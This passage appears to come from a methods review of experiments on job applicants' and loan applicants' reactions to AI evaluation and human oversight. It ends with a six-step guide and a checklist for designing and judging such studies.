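Many of those who dropped out may have been less interested in a new job. Five months later, 16 per cent of them reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21 per cent of those who had completed the interview and failed it. Since those who failed did not get their new jobs through the interview, Aka and colleagues think that completing it was partly a sign of motivation. Gender, education, experience and the quality of the CV together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who dropped out.

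### When applicants learn who will evaluate them

To separate dislike of the AI from dislike of the interview, a researcher has to keep the interview the same and change only who judges it. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Brave New World of Hiring* with 3,296 applicants for real jobs in the United States as programmers, web designers or content creators.

Most applicants (2,535) received an invitation to record answers to five questions without an interviewer. The researchers randomly varied whether these applicants would record audio or video, and whether the invitation said that an AI or the hiring team would evaluate the answers. Another 94 received an invitation to a live Zoom interview. The remaining 667 only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested.

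| Next step | Applicants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% |
| Live interview | 68% |
| Recorded audio, hiring team evaluates | 44% |
| Recorded audio, AI evaluates | 42% |
| Recorded video, hiring team evaluates | 39% |
| Recorded video, AI evaluates | 36% |

Applicants were about 3 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview if an AI would evaluate it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.170). With about 1,250 people in each group, the standard error is roughly 2 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 1. The result is compatible with no effect and with the drop of about 4 points that Irlenbusch and colleagues found when British participants could apply for small paid jobs.

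Replacing the live interview with a recording had a much larger effect, lowering completion by 28 points. Even allowing for the small live group, these applicants cared far more about how the interview worked than about who evaluated it. Vignettes about oversight can hide this difference because they make the evaluator the main feature of the case and omit the practical details that lead people to drop out.

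An average effect close to zero can also hide opposite reactions. In an earlier experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job and told applicants, at random, that either AI software or a hiring team would evaluate them (*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, 2024). Women were more likely to complete the application when they expected an AI, and men were less likely to, which narrowed the gap between them by 36 per cent. The total number of completed applications did not fall. Surveys of other job seekers suggested that women expected less bias from the software than from people.

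This pattern may not be general. In the 2026 experiment, women were 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and the gap did not depend on which of the four versions they faced. In the British experiment, both sexes applied less often when an AI evaluated them. Still, the 2024 result shows why a human evaluator won't reassure everyone, since an applicant who expects prejudice from a hiring team may see human oversight as a risk.

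### A vignette beside the real invitation

Avery and colleagues also ran a vignette experiment, which allows a rare comparison of imagined and real reactions to the same hiring process. They recruited 606 people through Prolific whose skills matched the advertised jobs and who said they would apply. Half read an invitation to a recorded video interview and half read an invitation to a live one, both based on the original emails. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to complete the interview.

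The averages were 8.01 for the recorded interview and 8.77 for the live one. These give little indication of how many people would turn up, so the researchers counted only answers of 9 or 10 as a yes. By this measure, 47 per cent would complete the recorded interview and 69 per cent the live one, close to the real figures of 40 and 68 per cent. A footnote in the article instead compares the vignette with real rates of 47 and 79 per cent, which do not match the article's main results. With either set of figures, the gap in the vignette was in the right direction but too small, at 22 percentage points against a real gap of 28 or 32.

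This is encouraging, but the close match in levels depends on the cut-off the researchers chose between yes and no. A cut-off of 8 would have produced higher rates for both interviews. The vignette also varied the type of interview, not the evaluator. It therefore supports using scenarios to predict whether a burdensome procedure will deter people, but it doesn't show how well they predict reactions to an AI or to a human who oversees one.

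The vignette is more informative about why people drop out. Respondents thought the recorded interview was less fair than the live one (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). They also believed that the employer had invited more of the applicants to it (35 per cent against 21 per cent). From these answers, the researchers calculated that respondents expected about 165 people to complete the recorded interview and 99 the live one. If everyone who completes the interview is equally likely to get the job, each person's chance falls by 40 per cent, from 1 in 99 to 1 in 165. Someone with no objection to automation could reasonably drop out because of these lower odds.

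A further test confirmed that expected competition matters. The average likelihood of completing the interview was 6.5 among respondents told that the employer had invited 75 per cent of applicants, and 8.5 among those told that it had invited 3 per cent.

### When the employer mentions AI before anyone applies

The people in the studies discussed so far had already applied for a job. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* examines people at an earlier stage, when they have only received a suggestion to apply. In this field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about one quarter lower when the message disclosed that AI had matched them with the job. There was no such difference between messages that said a human had made the match and messages that gave no source.

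An earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023), describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 4,534 students at an American university. Employers chose keywords, software searched for them in students' LinkedIn profiles, and the students received emails about short-term paid projects. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell one group that an algorithm had recommended them and another that the employer had. They told a third group nothing about the source. Because all three groups were selected the same way, any difference between them came from the wording.

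The outcome was whether students clicked on the link to the job, which they did 8.2 per cent of the time. Mentioning the algorithm lowered this rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 28 per cent. Mentioning the employer changed it by only 0.1 percentage points compared with giving no source. Bana and Boudreau suggest that people assume a recommendation comes from an employer unless they read otherwise.

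If so, announcing human involvement should have little effect on people who don't know that an algorithm is being used. A bank that tells Maria "a loan officer has reviewed your application" may only confirm what she already assumed. The sentence could affect her more if she has just read that an algorithm assessed her, as in most vignettes.

The two versions of the study explain the drop differently. In the 2023 draft, it was concentrated among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, who were 4.8 points less likely to click, and Bana and Boudreau read this partly as a dislike of unfamiliar technology. The newer version emphasises expectations about competition, the quality of the match and the information the AI uses, and reports that these were most closely related to participation among jobseekers with a technical background. Both explanations may be partly right,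 but a dislike of unfamiliar technology could fade as people get used to AI, whereas the belief that an AI invites more rivals will last as long as it is true.

Keppeler (2024), in *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, found a similar reaction in the public sector. The experiment involved 2,000 people and a public organisation that approached possible candidates instead of waiting for applications. Disclosing that the organisation used AI significantly reduced candidates' interest in the offer. Keppeler also reports that the AI could predict which candidates the organisation's managers would consider a good fit, so the loss of interest was not simply a response to a system that chose badly.

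### Why the results point in different directions

| Experiment | What varied | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI interviewer, human interviewer or a choice | Choosing an interviewer | 78% chose the AI |
| Aka and colleagues | AI interview or no interview at this stage | Completing the interview | About 25% of those invited |
| Avery and colleagues (2026) | AI or hiring team evaluates; type of interview | Completing the next step | 3 points lower with AI, not significant |
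| Avery and colleagues (2024) | AI or hiring team evaluates | Completing the application | Women more likely with AI, men less |
| Bana and Boudreau | Message names AI, the employer or no source | Clicking on a job link | 2.3 points lower with AI |
| Keppeler | Whether the employer disclosed AI | Interest in an offer | Lower with AI |

The results disagree less than they seem to. Clicks fell by 2.3 percentage points and completed interviews by about 3, which is almost the same amount. Only the drop in clicks is statistically significant, largely because a rate near 8 per cent varies less by chance than one near 40. The drop in clicks also looks larger in relative terms, because 2.3 points is 28 per cent of the base rate for clicks, while 3 points is only about 7 per cent of the completion rate.

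The contrast with the Philippines is real, however. Avery and colleagues set out a simple condition that helps to explain it. A person continues with an application if

probability of success × value of the job − costs ≥ value of the best alternative

Using an AI can change every part of this condition, and the changes differed between experiments. In the Philippines, Anna reduced the burden on applicants by making interviews easier to schedule, while at micro1 the AI interview added half an hour of work. Applicants with identical feelings about AI could therefore have a large positive reaction in the first case and a large negative one in the second.

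The use of an algorithm probably also affected the chance of success differently in the two settings. The American students could take an algorithmic recommendation as a sign that many others had received the same email. PSG Global Solutions interviewed nearly every eligible applicant, and its recruiters judged each one against a fixed standard because client firms always needed more staff, so an AI interviewer gave applicants less reason to fear extra competition. This last point is an inference from how the company hires, since Jabarian and Henkel did not ask applicants how many rivals they expected.

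As in the British experiment, the same dislike of AI also changes more decisions when more people are already close to giving up. A student loses almost nothing by ignoring an unexpected email, while someone who has travelled to a recruitment centre for a job that pays well by local standards has much more to lose. The Philippine experiment also misses people who never apply to companies known for using AI interviewers, because it begins with those who applied.

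The AI's task also differed between the experiments. It chose whom to contact in the student experiment, asked questions in the Philippines and judged answers in the experiments by Avery and colleagues. People may mind being questioned by a machine less than being judged by one, especially when they know a human will judge their answers. No experiment has varied the task while keeping everything else the same.

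Experience could explain only part of the remaining difference. The students and Keppeler's candidates only read about an AI, while the Philippine applicants talked to one. This could account for the applicants' favourable ratings after the interview, and it would agree with Dong and colleagues' argument that people forecast their reactions to AI too negatively. But it can't explain most of the choices, because applicants chose an interviewer before the interview, when some had at most heard Anna explain how it worked.

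Applicants may also take the use of AI as a sign that a company is modern, or that it won't spend time on its staff. In the vignette by Avery and colleagues, participants expected about the same pay and working conditions with both types of interview, so this signal mattered less there than expected competition and fairness. Applicants might judge a public organisation by stricter standards than a call centre recruiter, which could contribute to Keppeler's result.

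### Human oversight remains untested in the field

In the Philippine experiment, every applicant who spoke to Anna heard that a human would decide. This assurance may be why 78 per cent chose the AI, or it may have made no difference. To find out, Jabarian and Henkel would have needed another group whose applications the AI decided by itself. If the same share of that group had chosen Anna, human authority would have had no effect on the choice, whereas a share of 50 per cent would have meant an effect of 28 percentage points.

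The experiments by Avery and colleagues come closer, because they tell some applicants that an AI will evaluate them. But the alternative is evaluation by a hiring team alone, so the experiments don't test a team that checks or uses the AI's scores. The best behavioural evidence on that combination is still the British experiment with small paid jobs.

One likely reason for the gap is that filling it would require an employer to let an AI reject some real applicants without human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts in the European Union. Companies can much more easily test an AI interviewer while their recruiters keep the final say, so most of the evidence concerns applicants who will be accepted or rejected by a human.

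These experiments also do not show how often people ask for human review when it is available, since none of them offered it to rejected applicants. The nearest figure is the 22 per cent of Philippine applicants who asked for a human interviewer (18 per cent of remote applicants and 31 per cent of those at a centre). This is a poor guide to appeals because these people had not yet received a decision, and the main drawback of asking for a human was a possible wait. A rejected applicant has a stronger reason to want a human, but also has to find out about the right to a review and make the effort to use it.

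A low rate of requests would be hard to interpret in any case. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applicants and 50 ask for a loan officer to look again. If all 1,000 knew they could ask, 5 per cent wanted a review enough to request one. If only 100 knew, half of those who knew they could ask did so. Others who knew may have wanted a review but not asked because they expected it to change nothing, much as Facebook's users expected the company to do as it pleased.

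People who ask for a human may also differ from those who don't. In the Philippines, they had slightly better test scores. If stronger applicants are also more likely to appeal, a bank that sees many appeals succeed could wrongly conclude that its algorithm makes mistakes just as often among customers who didn't appeal.

All six experiments concern recruitment, so they offer no direct evidence on loans, welfare benefits, exam grades or the removal of online posts. Job seekers can usually apply elsewhere, so researchers can observe their dislike of a procedure when they drop out. Maria may be able to go to another bank, but a person who needs unemployment benefit has only one agency to apply to. Claimants might apply at the same rate with or without human oversight, even if they strongly wanted it, so a rating could reveal an objection that their behaviour would not.

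## Designing a study whose result carries over

A researcher can design a study of human oversight in six steps, shown here using Maria's bank as the example. The last step adds a group that only imagines applying, which the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues lacked. The order matters because a larger sample at step 5 won't fix a vague question at step 1.

### Step 1: Fix the claim

Before writing a scenario, the researcher should write one sentence that the study could prove wrong, such as "Among adults in Germany who have applied for a loan in the past two years, more will apply to a bank where an officer checks every rejection than to one where an algorithm decides alone." This sentence specifies the people, the form of oversight, the comparison and the outcome. It gives only the direction of the difference, not its size or a ranking.

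The researcher also has to decide whose position respondents will take. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people, some in the role of a reader and others in the role of a writer, whether writers should reveal that they had used AI. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less necessary. The study shows that changing the respondent's role can reverse the direction of an effect, although it did not examine oversight. A bank that wants to know what applicants will do should therefore ask respondents to answer as applicants.

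Some claims don't suit a vignette. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, warn that imagined cases are unlikely to produce realistic answers about some high-stakes decisions, such as company mergers. They also advise researchers to match the sample to the population and to choose a situation that respondents know. If only students are available, the researcher can replace Maria's loan with a student overdraft and narrow the claim to match.

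Registering the claim in advance lets readers check whether the conclusion differs from it. Irlenbusch and colleagues registered hypotheses about women, men and the disclosure of gender, but none about competitiveness. Their conclusion that AI mainly deters people who dislike competition is therefore exploratory and needs a new test.

### Step 2: Write the oversight condition

A typical vignette contains a sentence such as "A human reviews the decision." A more informative version, with invented figures, would be:

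> The algorithm proposes to reject Maria's application. A loan officer then spends about six minutes reading her application, her payslips and the algorithm's estimate. The officer can approve the loan without asking a manager. Officers approve the loan in 4 of every 100 cases where the algorithm proposes a rejection.

Respondents now know the officer's authority, information, time per case and override rate. Aguinis and Bradley recommend taking such values from actual cases and asking people like the intended respondents whether the values are realistic. For Maria's case, the researcher could get the time per file and the override rate from the bank's records. If banks differ widely, a second version could describe an officer who spends 40 seconds per file and approves 3 in every 1,000.

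The override rate can also affect what readers believe about the algorithm. People who read that officers approve 4 of every 100 applicants the algorithm proposes to reject may conclude that it makes mistakes, while readers of the fully automated version have no such evidence. Both groups should therefore read the same estimate of the algorithm's errors, for example that 10 of those 100 applicants would have repaid. Readers of the version with an officer could also learn that 3 of the 4 applicants the officer approves are among those 10. A bank can only estimate these figures, because it never sees whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

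If the claim is about how applicants react to the bank's own letter, the vignette should describe human oversight in a short sentence that copies the letter's wording. A further condition should use the detailed description. If more people apply after reading the short sentence than after reading the details, some of the sentence's appeal comes from assumptions that the bank's practice doesn't justify.

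Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, hypothesise that people judge a system's fairness mainly against their own picture of how it works, and they note that few researchers have studied these pictures. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which people examine information closely if they have the motivation and mental capacity, and otherwise rely on simple cues. A respondent with nothing at stake might treat the word "human" as such a cue. Lindermayr and colleagues have not yet tested their framework, but a researcher can measure respondents' assumptions with a few cheap questions:

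- How many minutes does the bank spend on a rejected application?
- Of 100 people the bank rejects, how many would have repaid?
- How long does Maria wait for an answer?
- How well did the bank treat its customers before it introduced this procedure?

These questions should come after the main outcome so that they don't draw attention to the officer before it is measured. If people who read "six minutes" answer "twenty", they either skimmed the description or didn't believe it. The last question is the placebo test for information equivalence.

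Researchers can also show participants the review instead of describing it. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue for immersive simulations when participants have to imagine a technology that doesn't exist yet. In their own field, the ethics of driverless cars, researchers began with written vignettes, moved on to illustrated choices and later used virtual reality. Oversight under the AI Act presents a similar problem because banks don't have to provide it yet.

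Immersion has drawbacks, however. Aguinis and Bradley found that fewer than 6 per cent of the vignette studies they reviewed in management journals used video, and they mention one team that had to hire five actors. An actor also gives the loan officer a face, an age and a manner, any of which could affect the result. A recording of the officer's screen with a running clock would show the information and time she had without adding these traits.

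### Step 3: Choose the arms

An arm is a group or condition that receives one version of the procedure. A study of oversight needs four:

| Arm | What happens to Maria's application |
|---|---|
| Human alone | An officer decides without an algorithm |
| Human with advice | An officer decides after seeing the algorithm's estimate |
| Algorithm with a check | The algorithm decides, but an officer can reverse a rejection before the letter goes out |
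| Algorithm alone | The algorithm decides and nobody looks at the file |

Comparing "algorithm alone" with "algorithm with a check" shows what the bank gains by adding an officer. Comparing "algorithm with a check" with "human with advice" shows the effect of letting her make the decision, and comparing "human with advice" with "human alone" shows how much the algorithm's advice helps or hurts. A study that includes only "human alone" and "algorithm alone" can't separate these three effects.

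Each arm needs a favourable and an unfavourable outcome, which makes eight conditions. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the outcome affected fairness ratings more than the style of explanation did. If every respondent reads about a refusal, the researcher can't tell whether an officer makes procedures seem fairer or only makes refusals easier to accept.

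In a vignette, the researcher can assign the outcome at random. This is harder with real decisions, because the officer and the algorithm may refuse different people. Even if candidates are randomly assigned to one or the other, the two groups of refused candidates may not be comparable. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking all candidates, before they learn the result, whether they would appeal if refused, and then acting on their answers. This method uses every candidate's answer and requires no false refusals. The decision to apply doesn't raise the same problem, since people make it before they know the outcome.

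The claim from step 1 determines whether each respondent should see one arm or several. If each sees only one, Aguinis and Bradley recommend giving everyone enough background to judge it. For example, the researcher could first explain how banks usually decide on loans.

In a conjoint experiment, drawing every feature independently can produce absurd combinations, such as a bank that decides automatically within seconds but takes ten days to reply. Aguinis and Bradley advise replacing these. They also recommend at least five scenarios per feature, plus four or five repeated ones to check whether people answer consistently. Wang and colleagues' hiring study varied six features, so it would have needed 30 scenarios per person under this rule, but each job seeker saw 16 systems. The rule matters most for describing how an individual decides, and Wang and colleagues could use fewer scenarios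 because they averaged over 1,919 people.

### Step 4: Choose the outcome measure

If the claim is about applying, the best outcome to measure is whether people apply. If it is about appeals, the researcher can let people who would be refused request a review by giving up some time or money.

To find out how much a review is worth to someone, economists can use a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant names the highest price she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she pays the drawn price and gets the review. Otherwise she keeps her money. Someone who names 60 pence pays 45 if the computer draws 45, and nothing if it draws 70. Her answer affects whether she buys the review but not the price, so she gains nothing by naming more or less than it is worth to her.

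The price participants offer also helps show why they want a review. If a successful review is worth £12 and 5 in 100 succeed, a review is worth 0.05 × £12 = 60 pence on average. A participant who knows these figures and still offers 90 pence may value the hearing itself, but she may also be overconfident or enjoy a gamble. Imagined payments are much less reliable. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which people overstated what they would pay by 35 to 200 per cent, often for public goods such as environmental services.

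Ratings are still useful for explaining behaviour, and for people such as benefit claimants who can't go elsewhere. Lindermayr and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fairness:

- distributive fairness, which concerns the outcome
- procedural fairness, which concerns how the decision-maker reached it
- interpersonal fairness, which concerns respect
- informational fairness, which concerns explanations

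A single average of fairness ratings can hide opposite changes, for example if an officer makes a procedure seem more respectful but less consistent. Lindermayr and colleagues expect fairness to contribute to acceptance without determining it, and think acceptance may also affect judgements of fairness. A correlation between the two therefore doesn't show which came first.

The questionnaire in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) measures several of these judgements separately. Some participants first rated whether hiring or bail decisions in their country were fair and treated people with respect. Participants also answered separate questions about how fair it was for job candidates that an algorithm made recommendations and whether they supported this. They then rated the fairness of such decisions again while imagining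 the algorithm in use in their country. A researcher could use initial ratings like these to test whether an officer's check appeals mainly to people who already trust banks.

### Step 5: Set the sample size

Suppose the researcher expects applications to fall from 33 to 29 per cent when the algorithm decides alone, roughly the drop that Irlenbusch and colleagues found. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is

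n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two application rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.29 × 0.71) / 0.04² ≈ 2,100

For a rating, the number of people needed in each group is n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d², where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 requires 2 × 7.85 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group.

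| Difference to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Applications fall from 33% to 25% | 500 |
| Applications fall from 33% to 29% | 2,100 |
| Applications fall from 33% to 31% | 8,500 |
| Ratings differ by 0.5 standard deviations | 63 |
| Ratings differ by 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| Ratings differ by 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |

Halving the difference a study must detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs. Measuring behaviour takes more people here mainly because the expected effect is smaller. A drop of 4 percentage points is only about 0.09 standard deviations, since individual decisions to apply vary so much. With 175 people per arm, a researcher would detect this drop only about one time in eight, so a nonsignificant result would be only weak evidence that there is no effect.

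The researcher should also allow for people who drop out or fail attention checks. Of the 1,248 people who started the British application experiment, 1,191 remained in the final sample. At that rate, the researcher would have to recruit about 2,200 people per arm to keep 2,100.

A study needs considerably fewer participants if each person decides under every arm. With 1,191 people making all four choices, Irlenbusch and colleagues estimated each drop with a standard error of 1.1 points, which gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of about 3.1 points (2.8 × 1.1). If they had divided the same people into four groups, the standard error would have been about 3.8 points and the smallest drop they could reliably detect about 10.6. However, as in any within-subjects design, participants can see what the researcher is varying.

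### Step 6: Run the same arms with imagined and real pay

To learn whether a vignette predicts behaviour, the researcher should randomly assign people from the same population to a version with real pay or one with imagined pay. Both groups should do the same tasks, read the same descriptions and choose among the same options. Slough and Tyson show that researchers can use the sign or size of two studies' results to judge external validity only if the studies have essentially the same design. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from the wording or the sample.

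People in the imagined version should receive a fixed fee equal to the average earnings in the real version, so that neither group is better paid on average. In the British experiment, average earnings were £5.98 for about 17 minutes.

The important comparison is between the two effects of oversight, not between the two average application rates. In this invented example, the averages are identical:

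| | Algorithm alone | Human with advice | Average | Effect of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pay | 29% | 33% | 31% | 4 points |
| Imagined pay | 25% | 37% | 31% | 12 points |

A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that real money makes no difference, although the imagined version triples the effect. Fitzgerald expresses the problem in a regression:

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

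Y is the decision to apply, D is 1 if a human decides and 0 if the algorithm does, and S is 1 if the pay is imagined and 0 if it is real. The hypothetical bias in the effect of oversight is β₃. In the example, β₁ is 4 points, β₂ is −4 and β₃ is 8. With half the people in each arm, the difference in average Y between imagined and real pay is β₂ + ½β₃ = −4 + 4 = 0, so a researcher cannot infer β₃ from it.

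Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both whether the stakes were real and one other factor. In the first, by Ceccato and colleagues, participants divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. They gave over nine percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The wording of the task also affected giving, and imaginary money changed that effect by more than nine points in the opposite direction, though this estimate was imprecise. In the second, people were 18 percentage points more likely to buy yogurt when they didn't have to pay, but the effect of a virtual supermarket on purchases did not differ detectably between real and imagined payment. In the third, imagined stakes raised people's numerical guesses by about six points out of 100 but barely changed how strongly an arbitrary number influenced them.

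These reanalyses show that a bias in the average does not reliably predict a bias in the effect. They don't show that imagined stakes usually distort effects, since two of the three interactions were not significantly different from zero and the third was imprecise. Fitzgerald adds that the bias can differ for every combination of treatment and outcome. A good match for fairness ratings of loan officers would therefore not justify using vignettes to predict appeals against exam grades.

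Estimating β₃ takes a large sample because it is a difference between two differences. If each person sees one arm, detecting an exaggeration of 8 points requires about 1,040 people in each of the four cells in the table, or 4,160 in total. Detecting an exaggeration of 4 points requires about 16,800. If each person instead decides under every arm, but only with real or only with imagined pay, roughly 2,800 people would be enough to detect 4 points. This estimate uses the standard error from the British experiment and assumes that imagined choices vary as much as real ones. At £5.98 each, participants for detecting 4 points would cost about £16,700 under the second design and £100,000 under the first, before platform fees and the evaluators' pay.

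To show that the vignette works, the researcher needs an equivalence test and a still larger sample. The test's limit might be 2 points if the bank would ignore a smaller error.

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* makes the general case for this kind of design. Researchers who suspect that a condition changes an effect can get especially strong evidence by randomly assigning that condition alongside the treatment, though limited funding or statistical power may make this impractical.

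Researchers can save money by paying for only some of the choices or some of the participants, drawn at random. Fitzgerald supports this if researchers tell everyone honestly how the draw works, but notes that most tests of the practice have also looked only at average outcomes. Random payment also allows a higher prize, since giving each person a one-in-ten chance of £160 has the same expected cost as paying everyone £16.

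Even then, the prize is far smaller than a mortgage. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) raised the stakes in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people depart from the standard theory of rational choice, and found that these departures became more common. A researcher who wants to generalise to large loans should therefore vary the size of the prize and test whether the effect of the officer changes.

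### Deception, debriefing and compensation

The imagined version needs no deception, because readers of a vignette know that Maria is invented. In the paid version, the researcher should actually carry out each procedure, as Irlenbusch and colleagues did. Deceiving participants, as in the experiment with Danielle, can weaken the results, because those who suspect that she doesn't exist may react to her as they do to the algorithm.

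To study wrongful refusals, Dong and colleagues gave some workers false verdicts. A researcher can often use genuine mistakes instead. In the British experiment, the correlation between evaluators' scores and the number of sums candidates had solved was as low as about 0.14 for some kinds of evaluation, so evaluators must often have overlooked the best candidate. The researcher knows who solved the most sums and can identify these cases afterwards.

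Anyone who lost money through such a mistake, or through a deliberately false verdict, should receive the full amount. Promising participants this in advance would remove the stakes the study is meant to create, so the researcher should describe the plan to an ethics committee before the study and pay participants promptly afterwards. The debriefing should explain who made the decision, which statements were untrue, and that a false refusal had nothing to do with the quality of the participant's work. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data.

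These safeguards are not enough for an experiment on real loans, where a refusal can deprive someone of a home and a small payment would not make up for that. A bank could still have an officer check every rejection and randomly vary whether its invitation to apply mentions the check. No applicant would lose the protection of the check or read a false statement. The experiment would measure the effect of announcing oversight, which is often what a bank wants to know, but not the effect of the oversight itself.

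### Checklist for judging a study

| Question to ask | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers register a claim that names the people, procedure, comparison and outcome? | Treat the finding as a hypothesis for another study |
| Did they compare an algorithm alone with the same algorithm plus a human? | The study measures a preference between humans and machines, not the value of oversight |
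| Did respondents learn the reviewer's authority, information, time and override rate? | The result concerns whatever reviewer they pictured |
| Did the researchers ask what respondents assumed about errors, delay and the organisation? | The effect may come from one of these assumptions |
| Did respondents take the role of the people in the claim, and do they resemble them? | Don't apply an onlooker's answer to an applicant, or a crowdworker's to a benefit claimant |
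| Did the researchers exclude careless and machine-written answers without unbalancing the groups? | Distrust the size of the effect, and possibly its sign |
| Did they include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes? | Limit the conclusion to the outcome that respondents saw |
| Did they measure the behaviour that the conclusion is about? | Read the result as an opinion or an intention |
| Is the confidence interval narrow enough to rule out effects that would matter? | Read "no effect" as "not known" |
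| Did they run the same arms with real consequences and compare the effects? | Don't use the size of the effect as a forecast |
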